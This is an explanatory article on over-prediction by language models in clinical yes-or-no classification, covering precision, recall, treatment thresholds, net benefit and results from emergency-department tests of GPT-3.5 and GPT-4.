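# Over-prediction by language models in clinical classification, and why precision matters for treatment decisions

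## How a language model labels a clinical note, and what precision and recall measure

A classifier is any procedure that sorts items into categories. In clinical classification, the items are patients or their records, and the question is usually yes-or-no, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or needs a bed. A classifier over-predicts when it gives the positive label far more often than positive cases occur. Such a classifier misses few true cases but raises many false alarms, which can lead to scans or courses of antibiotics that patients did not need.

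Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of this sorting. They suit it because much of a medical record is free text. Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, looked for patients who had lived in a nursing home or similar facility in the year before admission. These patients often carry drug-resistant bacteria. In one group of Maryland hospitals, the coded admission field would have identified 33% of them, while GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, identified 97% from the admission notes.

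### From a prompt to a label

The model needs no special training to label a note. The user writes a prompt containing the note and a question, and the model's reply supplies the label. Goodman and colleagues told the model that it was a physician, defined a long-term care facility, appended the whole note and asked for a yes or no reflecting "your best guess", followed by the reasoning and a supporting quotation. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 46 models on 380 notes and 29 conditions, with a separate prompt for every pair of note and condition. The models answered in free text and did not always finish with the required yes or no, so another model converted each answer into one or the other.

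The answer word comes out of a calculation. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first step and turned them into a score. They worked with medical images, but the method is the same for notes:

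score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "no" has 0.30, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.45/0.75, or 0.60. If the software always prints the more likely of the two words, it prints "yes" exactly when the score is above 0.5.

"Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, so their probabilities have to be added together, as *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes. If the model writes out an argument before it answers, the final word depends on that argument. Wienholt and colleagues suspect that this would skew the score heavily, but they left the question open.

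### An operating point nobody chose

The score only measures how much likelier one word is than another after one particular prompt, so a cutoff of 0.5 doesn't necessarily correspond to an even chance of disease. Each cutoff gives the classifier a recall, the share of true cases that it flags, and a specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. This pair of numbers is called the operating point. Lowering the cutoff raises recall and lowers specificity.

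The default cut-off of 0.5 can be far from any that a clinician would choose. Wienholt and colleagues tested MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, on chest radiographs. Asked whether an image showed support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers, the model answered yes for 99.4% of the images that did and 89% of those that did not. For 11 of 13 findings, however, the cut-off with the highest sum of recall and specificity was below 0.5, so the default gave fewer yes answers than that cut-off would have. This may be partly because the prompt included an instruction to answer no whenever the evidence was indeterminate.

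Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, found the opposite tendency, with all four models they tested leaning towards HIGH. They turned the data of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset into short text descriptions and had each model label each woman's risk as HIGH or LOW. The prompt contained nothing about the consequences of errors. The models labelled 88% to 98% of the women with diabetes HIGH (a recall of 0.88 to 0.98), but they also gave that label to between 51% and 72% of the women without diabetes. They argue that any model that makes recommendations has "an implicit default operating point", whether or not anyone has examined it.

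A user who can see the score can change the cutoff. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) follows the usual method. It computes a score for each text, chooses the cutoff on one labelled set of 100 examples, then applies it to another set of 200.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that outside users cannot get token probabilities from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or any Claude model, and can get them from GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. Users without token probabilities can instead ask the model to write a probability as text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) warns that this number is not guaranteed to match the probabilities inside the model. In Wienholt and colleagues' image tests, MedGemma-27B's written probabilities separated cases less well than the score based on token probabilities,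 and the difference was significant on five of six datasets.

### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Each label, set beside the truth, has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a correct flag, and a false positive (FP) is a flag on a patient who does not have the condition or need the action. A false negative (FN) is a missed case. A true negative (TN) is a non-case that the classifier rightly left alone. With N for the total number of notes, the measures are these:

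| Measure | In words | Formula | Name in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flags that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | positive predictive value |
| Recall | share of true cases flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | sensitivity |
| Specificity | share of non-cases left unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | specificity |
| Prevalence | share of notes that are truly positive | (TP + FN) / N | prevalence |
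| Flag rate | share of notes flagged | (TP + FP) / N | test positivity rate |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | F1 |

Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of true positives, but serve different purposes. Recall matters to someone who wants to know what share of cases the model missed. A doctor seeing a flagged patient needs precision, because she has only the flag to go on and does not know whether the patient is a true case. F1 combines the two into one number that is closer to the lower one. It does not include true negatives, which is one reason people criticize it.

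"Truth" in these formulas means the reference standard, the labels researchers score the model against. These labels usually come from people reading charts, who sometimes make mistakes. Goodman and colleagues revised their prompt, ran it on 1,067 notes from Johns Hopkins, and got 41 false positives. On a second reading, 35 of the 41 turned out to be errors by the human reviewers.

### Why precision falls when cases are rare

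Recall and specificity each describe one group of patients, the cases or the non-cases. Precision mixes the two groups, so it depends on how large each one is. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. The probability that a flagged patient is a true case equals the probability of a flag given a case, times the probability of a case, divided by the overall probability of a flag:

P(case | flag) = P(flag | case) × P(case) / P(flag)

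The left side is precision, and the numerator is recall times prevalence. Flags come from two places. Cases contribute recall × prevalence, and non-cases contribute (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Hence:

precision = recall × prevalence / [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If a model with 95% recall and 80% specificity labels 10,000 notes with a prevalence of 5%, it flags 475 of the 500 true cases. It also flags 20% of the 9,500 non-cases, which is 1,900 notes. Only 475 of the 2,375 flags are correct, so precision is 20% despite the high recall.

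Researchers often test on a balanced sample instead, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. On 5,000 cases and 5,000 non-cases, the same unchanged model produces 4,750 true positives and 1,000 false positives, so its precision is about 83%. The last two columns below are for a classifier that labels every note positive.

| | Model, 5% prevalence | Model, balanced sample | Always yes, 5% prevalence | Always yes, balanced sample |
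|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 475 | 4,750 | 500 | 5,000 |
| False positives | 1,900 | 1,000 | 9,500 | 5,000 |
| False negatives | 25 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| True negatives | 7,600 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag rate | 23.75% | 57.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 20% | 83% | 5% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

When cases are rare, precision is low unless specificity is very high. At 5% prevalence and 95% recall, a model needs 95% specificity for half of its flags to be correct, and close to 99% for four in five.

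Goodman and colleagues saw this in real notes. In the first hospital group, where 7.5% of the notes were positive, their original prompt had 97% recall, 98% specificity and 78% precision. At Johns Hopkins, where 4.5% were positive, recall was 96% and specificity 93%, and precision fell to 40%. With the Hopkins recall and specificity but the first group's prevalence, the formula gives a precision of about 53%, so the five-point drop in specificity reduced precision more than the lower prevalence did.

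### The classifier that always answers yes

A classifier that flags every note has perfect recall and zero specificity. Its precision equals the prevalence, since the flagged notes are simply all the notes. Write p for prevalence: TP is then pN, FP is (1 − p)N and FN is zero, so

F1 = 2p / (2p + 1 − p) = 2p / (1 + p)

Flagging every note in a balanced sample gives an F1 of 0.67, which sounds like a modest success but requires no knowledge of the notes. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that flagging everything is the best strategy under F1 for a classifier with no information. Suppose a batch contains *a* true cases, which make up a proportion *p* of the notes, and the classifier flags *c* notes blindly. On average *cp* of those flags are correct, so the expected F1 is 2*cp*/(*a* + *c*). This fraction increases with *c*, so it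 is highest when the classifier flags every note.

Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, did this in the tests of Mukherjee and colleagues, with recall of 100.0% and precision of 15.1%. The reference labels contain 1,666 positives among 11,020 pairs of note and condition, so the prevalence is also 15.1%. The formula gives an F1 of 26.3%, which matches the reported figure. The model's successor, Qwen 2 0.5B, did nearly the reverse and found only 0.8% of the true cases. Its precision was 17.8%, with the prevalence well within the confidence interval, and its F1 was 1.5%. Neither model's answers show any sign of information about the patients, but their F1 scores differ by almost 25 points.

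The baseline also differs between conditions. Among the 200 discharge notes in that dataset, 109 were positive for hypertension and one for HIV infection, so flagging every note would give a precision of 54.5% for hypertension and 0.5% for HIV. A precision of 50% would be below the baseline for hypertension but far above it for HIV, which makes precision almost impossible to interpret without the condition's prevalence.

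### Over-prediction and weak discrimination

Over-prediction, then, means a flag rate well above prevalence, with high recall and low precision as the result. Always answering yes is its limit. Most papers do not report a flag rate, but the ratio is easy to recover from figures they do report:

flag rate / prevalence = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) = recall / precision

In the example at 5% prevalence, the model raises 4.75 flags for every true case. On the balanced sample it raises 1.15, so a balanced test can hide almost all of the over-prediction. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, Llama 3 8B had recall of 83.8% and precision of 34.6%, or about 2.4 flags per true case. GPT-4 had recall of 60.9% and precision of 83.1%, or about 0.7 flags per true case, which is under-prediction.

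Overprediction has a second meaning in the medical literature. When *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* refers to systematic overprediction, it means that predicted risks exceed observed rates. This is a fault of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. A model that overstates risk can still flag a reasonable number of cases if the decision threshold is high enough.

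A screening test should flag more people than have the disease, so a high flag rate is not a fault in itself. How many more it should flag depends on the treatment threshold, which is the probability of disease above which treatment does more good than harm.

Low precision can come from a badly placed cutoff or from a poor ability to tell cases from non-cases, and the remedies differ. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates these two causes. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied it to language models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. In this theory, "sensitivity" is the ability to distinguish the two classes, not recall as in medicine, and the "criterion" is the tendency to give one answer rather than the other. A bias towards one answer shifts the criterion equally for every text without changing their order.

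In medical statistics, discrimination is the ability to separate cases from non-cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats it as a separate domain from calibration and from classification at a fixed cut. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) for every possible cut. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 means every case scores higher than every non-case.

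Wienholt and colleagues report clear examples of each fault. When asked whether a chest radiograph was free of findings, MedGemma-27B always answered no, so at the default cut of 0.5 it labelled every patient abnormal. Its scores still separated normal from abnormal images well, with an AUROC of 0.921, and with the cut moved to 0.005 it recognised 94.5% of the normal images at a specificity of 69.6%. On a set of retinal photographs for glaucoma, the AUROC was 0.494, which is about chance, so no cut can help. Qwen 1.5 0.5B's uniform yes could come from either fault or both, and nobody can tell which without the scores.

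Often both faults are present, and detailed enough results can show how much each contributes. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3 Instant write down a probability of death for 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain, of whom 86 died. The inputs were 18 structured variables rather than notes. The AUC was 0.874. At a cut of 0.5, recall was 96.5% and specificity was 56%, which works out to a precision of about 35%, and the model flagged more than half of the patients. At a cut of 0.86, chosen to balance the two kinds of error, recall and specificity were both about 76% and precision rose to roughly 44%. The model still flagged about a third of the patients when a fifth had died, because a cut chosen that way does not account for prevalence.

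A conventional statistical model, trained on the outcomes of 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals, had an AUC of 0.913. At its balanced cut, recall and specificity were both about 83%, and precision was about 54%. The language model cannot match this at any cut, because it ranks the patients less accurately and moving the cut does not change the ranking.

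## How precise a positive label must be before it justifies treatment

Kuo and colleagues chose their cutoff of 0.86 to balance two error rates. A flagged patient may not be ill, so a doctor deciding whether to treat needs a different number, based on how much the treatment helps people who are ill and how much it harms people who are not.

### The treatment threshold

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the standard answer in 1975, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The benefit of treatment, B, is the utility of treating a sick patient minus the utility of leaving that patient untreated. The harm, H, is the utility of leaving a well patient untreated minus the utility of treating that patient.

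Let p be the probability that the patient is sick. Treatment then gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so treating is better on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, pt. It depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, whatever units the doctor uses to measure them.

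The threshold for treatment can be very low. The lecture slides *Treatment Thresholds & Value of Information* give the example of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, for a possible recurrent pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs). On a scale where an untreated healthy patient has an expected outcome of 1, a patient with a clot scores 0.990 with the drug and 0.750 without it, and a healthy patient who takes the drug scores 0.992. The drug's benefit to a patient with a clot is therefore 0.240 and its harm to a healthy patient is 0.008, so the threshold is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.240), or 3.2%. At that threshold, it is reasonable to treat 31 people when only one of them has a clot.

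Treatment thresholds can also be high. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, surveyed 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, about three cases of pulmonary embolism and three of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer with dangerous treatments. For each case, participants rated how much they would regret failing to treat a patient who needed treatment and treating one who did not. The thresholds in the third column use the ratio of these two ratings in place of B/H.

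| Case | Median benefit/harm ratio | Implied threshold | Would treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, treatment safest | 5.26 | 16% | 100% |
| Embolism, base case | 3.18 | 24% | 98% |
| Embolism, treatment riskiest | 0.98 | 51% | 39% |
| Leukaemia, treatment safest | 1.94 | 34% | 88% |
| Leukaemia, base case | 1.00 | 50% | 66% |
| Leukaemia, treatment riskiest | 0.50 | 67% | 20% |

The precision needed to justify treatment depends on how dangerous the treatment is. The probability of embolism was 50% in all three embolism cases, but the share of doctors who would treat fell from 100% to 39% as the treatment became more dangerous. If a model's flags had a precision of 50%, nearly all of these doctors would act on them in the first case, but most would not in the third.

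The survey also found that respondents' actual thresholds differed from calculated ones. Thresholds based on published data favoured treatment even in the riskiest embolism case, but 61% of respondents declined it, although the survey had explained the rule beforehand. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues found that models that include regret fitted the answers better than the plain formula.

Doctors in different countries also disagree about how probable a disease must be before they treat it. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 American and Swiss clinicians short case descriptions with randomly varied probabilities of disease. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, the Americans started treatment at a 76% probability and the Swiss at 58%. For pneumonia, the Americans started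 at 48% and the Swiss at 64%, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

These figures look high compared with 3.2%, partly because the clinicians could also order a test. Pauker and Kassirer covered that option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). When a test is available, there are two thresholds instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and in between, test and act on the result. The middle range is wider when the test is more accurate and less harmful.

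Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi (1999) discuss the formula's limits in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary on the 1975 paper. The formula assumes, among other things, that the patient has one illness or none and that a well-defined, effective treatment exists. They add that people understand probabilities poorly and have difficulty measuring utilities. They think people accept this kind of analysis more easily for populations than for individuals. A hospital setting a policy for thousands of flags is closer to the population case.

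Even a correct positive label does not mean that the patient will benefit from treatment. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, consider a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug's benefit equals its harm when the patient's risk of a heart attack is 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

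Those thresholds apply to a model that predicts heart attacks. Suppose the model instead flags heart disease, and half of untreated patients with the disease go on to have an attack. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues calculate the threshold for the diagnosis by dividing the harm of treatment by the product of the relative risk reduction and an untreated patient's risk of the bad outcome. For the weaker drug, that is 0.01/(0.10 × 0.5), or 20%. A flag for the disease therefore has to be twice as precise as a flag for the attack to justify the same drug.

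### Net benefit

The threshold applies to one patient with a known probability. To judge a classifier, one has to add up the good and harm over everyone it labels. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to do this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure is called net benefit. For n patients it is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

The weight pt/(1 − pt) is the odds at the threshold and equals H/B. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so the harm of nine unnecessary treatments cancels out the benefit of one correct treatment. At 50% it is 1, so one unnecessary treatment is enough to cancel out that benefit.

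Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg compare the net benefit calculation to that of an importer who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars. True positives are the income, false positives are the expenditure, and the threshold sets the exchange rate between them. The result is in units of true positives, so a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cases per 100 patients with no false positives.

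Now suppose that doctors treat every flagged patient and nobody else. Net benefit is positive when

TP > FP × pt/(1 − pt)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − pt gives TP × (1 − pt) > FP × pt. Adding TP × pt to both sides then gives TP > pt × (TP + FP), and dividing by the number of flags gives

TP / (TP + FP) > pt

Treating every flagged patient does more good than harm exactly when precision is above the treatment threshold. This condition doesn't depend on recall, so a model could find 99% of cases and still do net harm if its precision were below the threshold and doctors treated everyone it flagged.

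Recall does affect the size of the gain, as another form of the same equation shows:

net benefit = flag rate × (precision − pt) / (1 − pt)

When precision is below the threshold, every additional flag of the same quality makes things worse. This is how over-prediction does its damage.

In the earlier example, the model flagged 2,375 of 10,000 notes and was right about 475, a precision of 20%. If the treatment threshold is 10%, net benefit is 0.0475 − 0.19/9, or about +0.026. Acting on the flags then has the same net benefit as finding 264 cases with no false alarms. If the threshold is 30%, net benefit is 0.0475 − 0.19 × 3/7, or about −0.034, so patients would be better off if the hospital had not run the model.

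Whether a positive label justifies treatment depends on the treatment, which sets the required precision, and on the hospital, because the same prompt can be more precise at one than at another. Goodman and colleagues' original prompt had a precision of 78% in the first hospital group and 40% at Johns Hopkins. If an action required a precision of at least 50%, doctors could have acted on the prompt's flags in the first group but not at Johns Hopkins.

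### Treating everyone and treating no one

A model also has to beat the policies that need no model. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero by definition. Treating everyone has a net benefit of

prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × pt/(1 − pt)

which is positive only when prevalence is above the threshold. The table compares the policies in the 10,000-note example, with the anticoagulant's threshold added.

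| Policy | Threshold 3.2% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat flagged patients | +0.041 | +0.026 | −0.034 |
| Treat everyone | +0.018 | −0.056 | −0.357 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treating everyone is better than treating only the flagged patients only if the unflagged patients are also likely enough to be ill to justify treatment. Of the 7,625 unflagged patients, 25 are true cases, or 0.33%. Acting on the flags is therefore the best of the three policies for any treatment threshold between 0.33% and 20%. Higher recall lowers the bottom of this range, and higher precision raises the top.

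Treating everyone can be at least as good as treating only the patients a model selects. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) used data on 740 men whose doctors had recommended a prostate biopsy because of a raised blood marker. About a quarter had cancer. The researchers plotted net benefit over a range of thresholds, a plot known as a decision curve. Choosing men for biopsy with a statistical model gave a higher net benefit than doing a biopsy on everyone only once the threshold reached about 10%, so the model didn't help a man who would want a biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer.

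### The average flag and the marginal flag

Precision is an average over flagged patients, whose chances of having the condition can differ widely. Suppose that 500 of the 2,375 flags in the example come from notes with strong evidence, and that 350 of these are correct. Of the remaining 1,875 flags, 125 are correct. Precision is 70% in the smaller group and 6.7% in the larger, although it is 20% overall.

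With a treatment threshold of 30%, acting on all the flags does harm, but acting on only the 500 strong ones gives a net benefit of about +0.029. A hospital that relied on the average precision would have rejected flags that were worth acting on. With a threshold of 10%, the average precision seems to justify acting on all the flags, but treating only the strong group raises net benefit from 0.026 to 0.033, because treating the weaker group does more harm than good. Doctors can't distinguish the two groups from a yes or no alone, so they need a reliable probability for each patient.

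When someone lowers a cutoff to catch more cases, the same reasoning applies to the precision of the additional flags. Assel and Vickers (2025) give an example in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*. In 10,000 patients, 2,000 of whom have cancer, a test with 90% recall and 60% specificity leads to 5,000 biopsies and finds 1,800 cancers. A test with 95% recall and 50% specificity leads to 5,900 biopsies and finds 1,900. The extra 900 biopsies find 100 cancers, so the precision of the extra flags is 11%. A clinician who would do up to ten biopsies to find one cancer should prefer the second test, even though its overall precision is lower (32% against 36%).

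Liu and colleagues give the general condition for the best operating point on the receiver operating characteristic curve:

slope = (H/B) × (1 / odds of the outcome)

The slope is the recall gained per unit of additional false-positive rate. With a threshold of 10% and a prevalence of 5%, it is 1/9 × 19, or about 2.1. Lowering the cutoff raises net benefit as long as each extra percentage point of false-positive rate adds more than about 2.1 points of recall. On a balanced sample, the required gain is only 0.11 points, so a team that tuned its cutoff for net benefit on such a sample would accept far too many false alarms in the clinic.

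### When a flag leads to a chart review

This section has so far assumed that a flag leads straight to treatment. In many proposed uses, it only sends the chart to a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to treat. A false positive then wastes a few minutes of reading, so much lower precision is tolerable.

The useful number here is how many charts someone has to read to find one true case, which is 1/precision. It is five at 20% precision and two and a half at 40%. In the 10,000-note example, where precision is 20%, staff would read 2,375 charts instead of 10,000 and miss 25 of the 500 cases. At three minutes a chart, that would take about 119 hours instead of 500, or 15 minutes for each case found.

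Reviewing a chart is a kind of test, so Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds apply to it. Kohn (2009) sets out the expected costs in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*. If the reviewer has recall r and specificity s, and reading a chart costs T, they are:

- leave the patient untreated: p × B
- treat at once: (1 − p) × H
- review first: p × (1 − r) × B + (1 − p) × (1 − s) × H + T

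Suppose a treatment has a threshold of 10%, so that B is 9 when H is 1. Suppose also that the reviewer has 95% recall and 95% specificity, and that the loss from reading a chart is a twentieth of the loss from an unnecessary treatment. For a flagged patient with a 20% probability of disease, the expected loss is 1.8 if she is left untreated, 0.8 if she is treated at once and 0.18 if her chart is reviewed first. Review has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 1.2% and 64%. It may therefore be worthwhile for flags precise enough to justify immediate treatment, as well as for many below the threshold.

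### The case for favouring recall, and the reply

People who prefer a model that over-predicts usually begin with the harm of a missed case. Liu and colleagues observe that clinical decision-makers usually see false negatives as worse than false positives, although this depends on whose perspective one takes. They cite Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found in 2026 that ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool from OpenAI, underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergencies. Untreated respiratory failure can kill a patient, which is much worse than the nuisance of an unnecessary trip to hospital.

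The mathematics supports this view when the threshold is low. Assel and Vickers also compare a test with 99% recall and 47% specificity with one with 60% recall and 90% specificity. At a prevalence of 20%, their precisions are 32% and 60%. Yet for a cancer that clinicians would investigate at a 10% risk, the first test has a net benefit of 0.151 and the second only 0.111. Per 10,000 patients, the first leads to 4,220 more biopsies and finds 780 more cancers, or about one for every 5.4 extra biopsies. Those biopsies are worth doing, because a 10% threshold means accepting up to 10 biopsies for each cancer found.

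A different argument, made by Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, is that clinicians can see false alarms but not missed cases. They discuss tools that search a patient's record for relevant passages and give only those to a language model, because the whole record is often too long. If the model states something false (a hallucination), the clinician can check it through a link to the source note. If the search misses an important note, nothing in the output reveals the gap, and the only complete remedy is to read the whole record, which the tool was meant to avoid. They expect search to improve more slowly than language models, so omissions will become the main limit on such tools.

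All eight clinicians interviewed so far in a study by the lead author raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked. Eight interviews can't establish how much harm omissions do, and Roberts and colleagues know of no large study that has measured it. But the asymmetry they describe is real and also applies to classification, since somebody may reopen a flagged patient's chart but never look at an unflagged patient's chart again.

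However, their argument supports over-prediction less than it might seem to, because failing to retrieve a note can cause false positives, not just missed cases. If the search overlooks the letter in which a cardiologist ruled out heart failure, for example, the model may wrongly label the patient as having it. Better retrieval would then improve precision as well as recall, but predicting positive more often would not make up for the missing letter.

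The argument also relies on someone checking the flags. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians seldom follow the links. Reviewers tire, especially when most alarms are false, and Liu and colleagues cite work by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians frequently missed a model's errors. In the 10,000-note example with a threshold of 30%, treating all the flagged patients does net harm. Review produces a net benefit only if the reviewers reject at least 792 of the 1,900 false alarms (42%) while keeping every true case, and that is before counting their time. If they approve most of the flags, the hospital is in effect treating on the flag alone, and precision must again exceed the treatment threshold.

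Whether higher recall justifies more false positives depends on the prevalence of the disease and the harm of the procedure. When Assel and Vickers lower the prevalence from 20% to 12.5%, the test with 99% recall is no longer the better choice at the 10% threshold. It leads to about 11 more biopsies than the test with 90% recall for every additional cancer found, and the clinician would accept only ten. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg note that a threshold below 2% or 3% would be hard to justify for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but might be plausible for a skin biopsy. Liu and colleagues found that stating these harms in the prompt does not reliably move a language model to the right operating point.

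The balance of harm and benefit also differs between patients with the same test result. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio of harm to benefit as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg imagine a man with school-age children who wants to find any lethal cancer while it is curable, and an older man whose doctor doubts the value of early detection. At a 7% risk of aggressive cancer, the first might reasonably have a biopsy and the second decline one, but a model with a fixed cutoff would give both men the same label.

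## Tests on past records: admission, scans, antibiotics and medication changes

Researchers usually measure a model's operating point by running it on old records and comparing its labels with what happened to the patients. The test is safe because nobody acts on the labels, and it can cover thousands of patients. The reference standard is the weak part because it is often just the decision a doctor made at the time, and doctors sometimes prescribe unnecessary drugs or send home patients who should have stayed.

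### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on emergency notes

Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, drew on 251,401 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They took only the history and physical examination from each doctor's note, then asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should be admitted to hospital, whether they needed a scan (X-ray, ultrasound, CT or MRI), and whether they needed antibiotics. The study counted what the hospital had done as the correct answer.

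Both models are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The study is still useful because it reports full counts for every prompt, both at the real prevalence and on balanced samples, and compares the models with a doctor who read the same text.

Williams and colleagues first tried four prompts on balanced samples of 10,000 visits, one sample for each question. Prompt A contained the question and an instruction not to explain the answer. Prompt B added an instruction to suggest the action only "if absolutely required". Prompt C kept that instruction but removed the ban on explanations, and prompt D added "Let's think step by step", a phrase meant to make a model reason before it answers. The table gives recall and then specificity, in percent.

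| Model and question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, admission | 100 / 7 | 98 / 29 | 94 / 35 | 92 / 37 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, scan | 98 / 13 | 96 / 22 | 96 / 23 | 96 / 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, antibiotics | 96 / 21 | 94 / 26 | 93 / 27 | 91 / 32 |
| GPT-4-turbo, admission | 100 / 24 | 98 / 40 | 98 / 42 | 98 / 37 |
| GPT-4-turbo, scan | 90 / 46 | 80 / 63 | 76 / 67 | 82 / 60 |
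| GPT-4-turbo, antibiotics | 63 / 86 | 54 / 90 | 50 / 91 | 52 / 91 |

With prompt A, GPT-3.5-turbo recommended admission for 96% of the visits, which is close to always answering yes. GPT-4-turbo also heavily over-predicted admission, but it under-predicted antibiotics, missing more than a third of the patients who had received them. Its tendency to answer yes therefore did not extend to every question, even with notes from the same department and a prompt of the same form.

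The prompt listed "0" for no before "1" for yes, so Williams and colleagues also checked whether the order mattered. They swapped the labels on 200 visits per question and got similar results.

### Precision at the real prevalence

The balanced samples can't be used to estimate how often a flag would be right in practice, so Williams and colleagues drew 1,000 visits at random, with the department's actual mix of patients. The hospital had admitted the patient in 238 of these visits, done scans in 630 and given antibiotics in 172. A resident physician (a doctor still in training) read the same extracts and answered the same questions. The counts below are for prompt A, and precision is calculated from them.

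| Question and reader | True positives | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, resident | 151 | 79 | 63% | 66% |
| Admission, GPT-4-turbo | 237 | 568 | 100% | 29% |
| Admission, GPT-3.5-turbo | 237 | 714 | 100% | 25% |
| Scan, resident | 527 | 109 | 84% | 83% |
| Scan, GPT-4-turbo | 562 | 188 | 89% | 75% |
| Scan, GPT-3.5-turbo | 619 | 314 | 98% | 66% |
| Antibiotics, resident | 96 | 142 | 56% | 40% |
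| Antibiotics, GPT-4-turbo | 106 | 117 | 62% | 48% |
| Antibiotics, GPT-3.5-turbo | 162 | 642 | 94% | 20% |

GPT-4-turbo missed only one of the patients whom the hospital admitted, but it wanted to admit 805 people when the hospital had admitted 238. That is 3.4 flags for every true case. Its precision of 29% is not far above the 24% that comes from admitting everyone. (On the balanced sample, 57% of its admission flags were correct.)

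Whether the resident or the model did better on admission depends on how bad an unnecessary admission is compared with a missed one. GPT-4-turbo found 86 more of the admitted patients than the resident did and raised 489 more false alarms. Their net benefit is equal when

86 = 489 × pt/(1 − pt)

which gives a threshold of 15%. Below that the model has the higher net benefit, and above it the resident does. To prefer the model, a department would have to accept more than 5.7 unnecessary admissions for each additional necessary one. The next table gives net benefit per patient at four thresholds, with prompt C added because it produced the model's best precision on this question.

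| Policy | Threshold 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompt A | 0.207 | 0.174 | 0.095 | −0.006 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompt C | 0.210 | 0.186 | 0.128 | 0.053 |
| Resident | 0.147 | 0.142 | 0.131 | 0.117 |
| Admit everyone | 0.198 | 0.153 | 0.048 | −0.089 |

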